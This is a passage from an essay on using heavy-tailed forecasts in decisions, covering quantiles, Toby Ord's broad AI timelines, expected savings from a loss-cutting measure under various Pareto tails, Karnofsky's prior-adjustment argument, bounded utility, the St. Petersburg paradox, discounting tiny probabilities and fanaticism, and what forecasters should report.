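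The quantile a decision needs depends on the penalties for error. Suppose a government sets aside a reserve for losses, and each dollar of shortfall costs it 19 times as much as each dollar it reserves unnecessarily. The best reserve is then the 95th percentile, or $1,000bn in the loss example, and the shape of the tail above that point doesn't affect it. If the ratio is 99 to 1, the best reserve is the 99th percentile, which is $2,200bn with a Pareto exponent of 2 and $5,000bn with an exponent of 1. The shape of the tail affects this reserve, but much less than it affects the mean.

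Gneiting also points out that no scoring rule makes expected shortfall the best forecast. An organisation therefore cannot rank forecasts of expected shortfall alone by their average scores, the way it can rank forecasts of a mean or a quantile.

### Dates and deadlines

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord argues against summarising AI timelines with any single number. Kokotajlo's median, for example, was four years away, with a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "4 years" as something like three to five. He adds that most people treat a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

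Ord suspects that some disagreements about timelines come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Those who worry about AI stress that it could transform the world within a few years. More conservative commentators reply that it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years. Both statements are true of Ord's own forecast, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

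He also thinks planning around one date is a mistake, because it leaves no room to hedge against early arrival or benefit from late arrival. He compares officials who pick whichever credible date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't.

Ord considers writing a book, which he thinks would take about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. If the book would be worthless after that arrival, its expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. This calculation uses the probability of arrival before a deadline, which can't be worked out from the mean or median alone. A forecaster with the same median of 2038 but an 80% interval from 2035 to 2042 would give the book nearly its full value.

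Ord accepts that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of acting early and sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. He guesses that if someone's best project would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

A plan depends on the mean date only if the same value accrues every year until AI arrives and the planner cares equally about every future year. Even moderate discounting removes most of the tail's effect. The lognormal and log-logistic curves that match Ord's median and upper limit have mean waits of roughly 50 and 330 years, but under either curve, $1m a year until transformative AI arrives is worth about $13m today at a 3% discount rate, because payments more than a century away add very little to that value.

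### A measure that cuts losses by 10%

Unlike dates, losses have to be paid, and the expected total of several losses is the sum of their means. Suppose a measure costs $5bn and would cut whatever loss occurs by 10%. In the loss example the median saving is $3.2bn, so a planner who relied on the median would reject the measure. If she used the expected saving instead, she would accept it under every tail in the original table, because even the lowest mean, $98bn, implies a saving of $9.8bn. She would reject it only if she capped losses in her calculation at about $112bn, although the forecaster gives a 27% chance of a larger loss.

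The measure will still probably cost more than it saves. It pays for itself only if the loss exceeds $50bn, which has a 41% probability. The planner accepts it because the savings in those cases are large enough to outweigh the cost in the others.

If the cost is $25bn, whether she should accept depends on the tail. The expected saving is $28.7bn with the unbounded lognormal and $27.5bn if she truncates it at $100,000bn, so she should accept in both cases. If she truncates it at $10,000bn, the expected saving falls to $21.3bn and she should decline. With a Pareto tail, the expected saving is $19.3bn for an exponent of 2, $24.3bn for 1.5 and $64.3bn for 1.1. She should accept only if the exponent is below about 1.47, and she can't tell from the forecaster's interval whether it is.

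The planner can average over the tails she considers possible. If exponents of 1.5 and 1.1 are equally likely, the expected saving is $44.3bn and she should buy the measure. Learning the true exponent would change her decision only if it were 1.5, in which case she would not buy the measure and would avoid a net cost of $0.7bn. With even odds, research that revealed the exponent is therefore worth at most $0.35bn to her, even though one mean is 2.6 times the other. Averaging fails if she gives any probability to an exponent of 1 or below, because the expected saving is then infinite.

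Sometimes the tail doesn't matter because the measure has no effect there. Suppose the measure cuts only the first $1,000bn of any loss by 10%, as an insurance policy with a payout limit might. With each loss capped at $1,000bn, the expected loss is $143bn for the unbounded lognormal and for every Pareto tail attached to the same body. The expected saving is therefore $14.3bn, so the planner should accept the measure if it costs $5bn and reject it if it costs $25bn, whatever the tail exponent.

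The tail matters far more for a measure that reduces only catastrophic losses. If the measure cut only the part of a loss above $1,000bn, and cut that part by 10%, its expected saving would be $5bn with an exponent of 2 and $50bn with an exponent of 1.1.

### Rough estimates and prior beliefs

All these calculations take the loss forecast at face value. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned against this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), where he criticised donors who multiply several rough guesses and act on the product. An unusually high estimate is often high because of error, even if the method is right on average. For example, a restaurant with three reviews that average 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews that average 4.75. Karnofsky thinks a donor should combine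 each estimate with a prior, meaning what she believed about similar projects before she saw the estimate.

If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal curves, the combined mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with a standard deviation of error that is also X. The weights are 1 for the prior and 1/X² for the claim, so the combined mean is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 1 gives a combined mean of 0.5, a claim of 10 gives 0.099 and a claim of 1,000 gives 0.001. Karnofsky applies this result to "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people if refused, and concludes that the threat should count for less the more people it covers.

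The same correction could reverse the $5bn decision. Suppose the planner treats the lognormal forecast as a rough estimate, and her own prior for such losses is a lognormal of the same width with a median of $1bn. Combining the two on a logarithmic scale gives a median of $5.6bn and a mean of $17bn. The expected saving falls to $1.7bn, so she should reject the measure. But if the forecaster already used similar background knowledge to set the interval, this adjustment would count that knowledge twice.

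The correction also depends on a tail, that of the prior. In a comment on the essay, Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but said that a lognormal prior is wrong for cases like Pascal's Mugging. If the prior has Pareto tails with an exponent α below 2, the combined mean for a very large claim of size X changes roughly in proportion to X^(1 − α). Making the claim 100 times larger then divides the combined mean by about 10 if α is 1.5, leaves it about the same if α is 1, and multiplies it by about 10 if α is 0.5. Karnofsky's reassuring result about huge claims therefore requires a prior with a thin enough tail, and that assumption may be as hard to test as the forecast.

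Ord also distinguished the goal of maximising expected value from the problem of calculating it, and thought Karnofsky had objected only to bad calculations. Dario Amodei, who worked out the formula for GiveWell, took the criticism to be broader. He thought expected value may be the right goal in theory, but explicit calculations usually mislead because they are too hard to do well, and heuristics tend to be more reliable. Neither argument supports making the median the headline figure instead. GiveWell considers the midpoint of an estimate of little use unless the reader also knows how large the error could be.

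### Bounded utility

A single infinite mean was causing problems long before AI forecasting. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars if the first heads comes on flip n. She has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4 and so on, so each possible length of the game adds $1 to her expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Yet she wins $4 or less three-quarters of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* cites Hájek and Smithson's observation that the paradox is contagious, because any option with some chance of leading to the game also has an infinite expected value.

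In 1728, Gabriel Cramér proposed a cap on the value of winnings, arguing that 20 million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than 10 million. If winnings above 2^m dollars count as 2^m, the expected value of the game is m + 1 dollars. A cap of about $17m, or 2^24 dollars, makes the game worth $25, and doubling the cap adds $1. Later writers restored the paradox by stating the prizes in units of utility, so that each prize is worth twice as much to the player as the one before. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that utility must be bounded.

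A planner with bounded utility treats losses beyond some point as no worse than losses at that point. If she sets the point at $1,000bn and otherwise counts every dollar equally, her expected saving is $14.3bn whatever the tail. The bound describes her values, which she may know better than she knows the exponent. But she would then pay nothing to reduce a $10,000bn loss to $1,000bn, and few governments would defend that. A bound of $10,000bn is more reasonable, but it makes the saving depend on the tail again, ranging from $18.8bn for an exponent of 2 to $25.8bn for an exponent of 1.

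*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that a bound on moral value can make a choice depend on facts the choice doesn't affect. If the total value of the world has a ceiling, the value of saving one more life depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling. A planner might then have to find out how many people lived well in ancient Egypt before choosing between two precautions today. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2023) defends this argument against objections from Russell and Goodsell. The problem is less serious for a finance ministry, which can cap the losses it counts from one event without claiming to measure the value of the whole world.

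### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another proposal leaves utility unbounded and ignores sufficiently unlikely outcomes. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, mainly because they live only once. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* illustrates the point with a choice between a certain gain of 990 and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of winning 1 million and a 99.9% chance of losing 10. The gamble's expected value is higher by 0.01. Someone who could take it millions of times would come out ahead, but a person with only one chance will almost certainly lose 10.

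The rule has to specify what counts as one outcome. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game with so many equally likely prizes that each is improbable. Anyone who ignored improbable prizes would ignore them all and see no value in an obviously good game. The loss forecast has the same problem, because any exact loss has a negligible probability.

A version called tail discounting avoids this by using the chance of a loss at least as large as a given amount. Once that chance falls below a threshold, all larger losses count as equal to the loss at the threshold, so a 1% threshold caps losses at the 99th percentile. The table shows the expected saving from the 10% measure, in billions of dollars, when the planner applies this rule.

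| Tail above the 95th percentile | Ignore below 1% | Ignore below 0.1% | Ignore below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 21.1 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 19.1 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 18.5 | 21.6 | 23.0 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 21.1 | 29.3 | 35.9 |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 22.4 | 33.9 | 45.4 |

The planner rejects the measure at $25bn under every tail if her threshold is 1%, but accepts it under three of the five if her threshold is 0.1%. She therefore has to defend the threshold as well as the exponent. Philosophers usually discuss far lower thresholds. At one in 100 million, a figure Rethink Priorities uses in its examples, the cap for an exponent of 1 would be five billion billion dollars, so the rule would exclude no loss that could actually occur.

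Rethink Priorities lists the arbitrary threshold among four objections to the rule. Another is that people who follow the rule can all neglect a danger they could have averted together. In an example from the philosopher Richard Chappell, an asteroid will destroy all life on Earth unless it is diverted, and a billion people could each make a moderate sacrifice that has a one-in-a-billion chance of diverting it. If they all act independently, they have a 63% chance of success. If each of them ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody acts. An analyst who assessed many small AI safety measures one at a time could reject all of them for the same reason.

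The essay defends a narrower version of the rule, for small probabilities that reflect doubt about which model of the world is right instead of known odds. The evidence may be too coarse to tell such probabilities apart when they are close together, and the threshold could be set at the point where this happens. This describes untestable tails well, but it doesn't justify treating them as zero. In the loss example, the evidence can't settle whether the chance of a loss above $10,000bn is 0.16% or 0.40%, but that is no reason to prefer 0% to either.

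Wilkinson defends the opposite view, called fanaticism, which holds that for any modest benefit and any tiny probability, some prize is large enough that the tiny chance of winning it is better than getting the benefit for certain. One of his arguments starts with saving one life for certain. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better, and saving vastly more lives with a very slightly lower probability seems better still. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson concedes that critics may find it easier to reject one of the steps than to accept the conclusion.

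He also replies to Monton that the state of the world depends on countless decisions by many people, not on one person's few gambles. If everyone maximises expected value, some long shots should succeed. That reply is weaker for a single global catastrophe, because its victims can't offset it against better results elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that no theory avoids the difficulty entirely, because each must either pursue tiny chances of enormous gains, turn down enormous gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, or give up transitivity.

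How much of this matters for a loss forecast depends on the tail. With the lognormal, the planner can ignore everything with a probability below 0.01% and still keep 97% of the mean. She doesn't need a view on fanaticism, since governments and insurers routinely prepare for events less likely than one in a thousand. With a tail exponent of 1 or below, the part of the mean she ignores is infinite however small her threshold is, and only a bound on possible losses or on their importance will make it finite.

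### What to report

A forecaster rarely knows every decision that readers will make with her forecast, so one number won't serve them all. Quantiles are the easiest addition. In the loss example, the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles are $1bn, $8bn, $32bn, $130bn and $1,000bn. Readers can use them to compare models and choose reserves, but they have to keep track of five numbers instead of one and still don't learn how large losses beyond the 95th percentile could be. For a timeline forecast, the forecaster also needs to give the probability that the event never happens.

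Organisations that combine several experts' views need quantiles even more. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) examined decades of expert forecasts with known outcomes. The errors in single-number forecasts had such fat tails that averaging more experts' forecasts made the results worse. When experts gave probability distributions, larger and more diverse panels improved the combined forecast's statistical accuracy. Cooke therefore recommends combining distributions and never point estimates.

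Exceedance probabilities are useful when a decision depends on whether an outcome passes a particular threshold. The chance of a loss above $50bn is 41%, and the chance of one above $250bn is 16%. The 10% measure breaks even at those losses for each of its two costs, and both probabilities come from the body of the distribution. For dates, the equivalent is the chance of arrival before a deadline. Readers with other thresholds have to interpolate, and the 16% alone doesn't show how far above $250bn a loss might be.

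A forecaster who publishes a mean should plot it against the bound for several tails. The next table shows the expected saving from the 10% measure, in billions of dollars, for several tails and four caps on losses. The last column gives the cap above which the planner should accept the measure if it costs $25bn.

| Tail above the 95th percentile | Cap $1,000bn | Cap $10,000bn | Cap $100,000bn | Cap $1,000,000bn | Decision reverses at |
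|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 14.3 | 24.3 | 28.1 | 28.6 | $13,000bn |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 14.3 | 18.8 | 19.3 | 19.3 | never |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 14.3 | 21.1 | 23.3 | 24.0 | never |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 14.3 | 24.6 | 32.8 | 39.2 | $11,000bn |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 14.3 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 48.8 | $8,500bn |

Readers can see whether the mean levels off across a row, in which case the cap hardly matters beyond that point, or keeps rising, in which case the cap largely determines the mean. But they have to understand what a cap is and study a whole table or chart, and the analyst has to run the model with several tails. The table also doesn't show which row to believe.

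The share of the mean that comes from the top 1% of simulation runs is a quicker warning. It is easy to understand, and most modellers can calculate it from runs they already have. The share is 41% for the unbounded lognormal, 23% for a Pareto exponent of 2 and 74% for an exponent of 1.1. But simulations usually underestimate it when the tail is heavy, for the same reason that they underestimate the mean. If the true mean is infinite, the share keeps rising towards 100% as the modeller adds runs. A low share can also result from a tight bound. Truncating the lognormal at $1,000bn, for example, reduces the share to 9%.

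The bound at which a decision reverses is the most useful of these figures to the person making that decision. For the $25bn measure, the reversal points in the table all lie near a tenth of a year's world output. A planner who is sure that no loss could be that large can reject the measure without choosing a tail. One who thinks larger losses are possible still has to decide whether the exponent is below about 1.47. Each reversal point applies to one measure at one price, so the analyst has to recalculate it for each new proposal, and it is of little use to readers with a different decision to make. If the measure cost $20bn instead of $25bn, the reversal point for an exponent of 1.5 would change from "never" to about $5,400bn.
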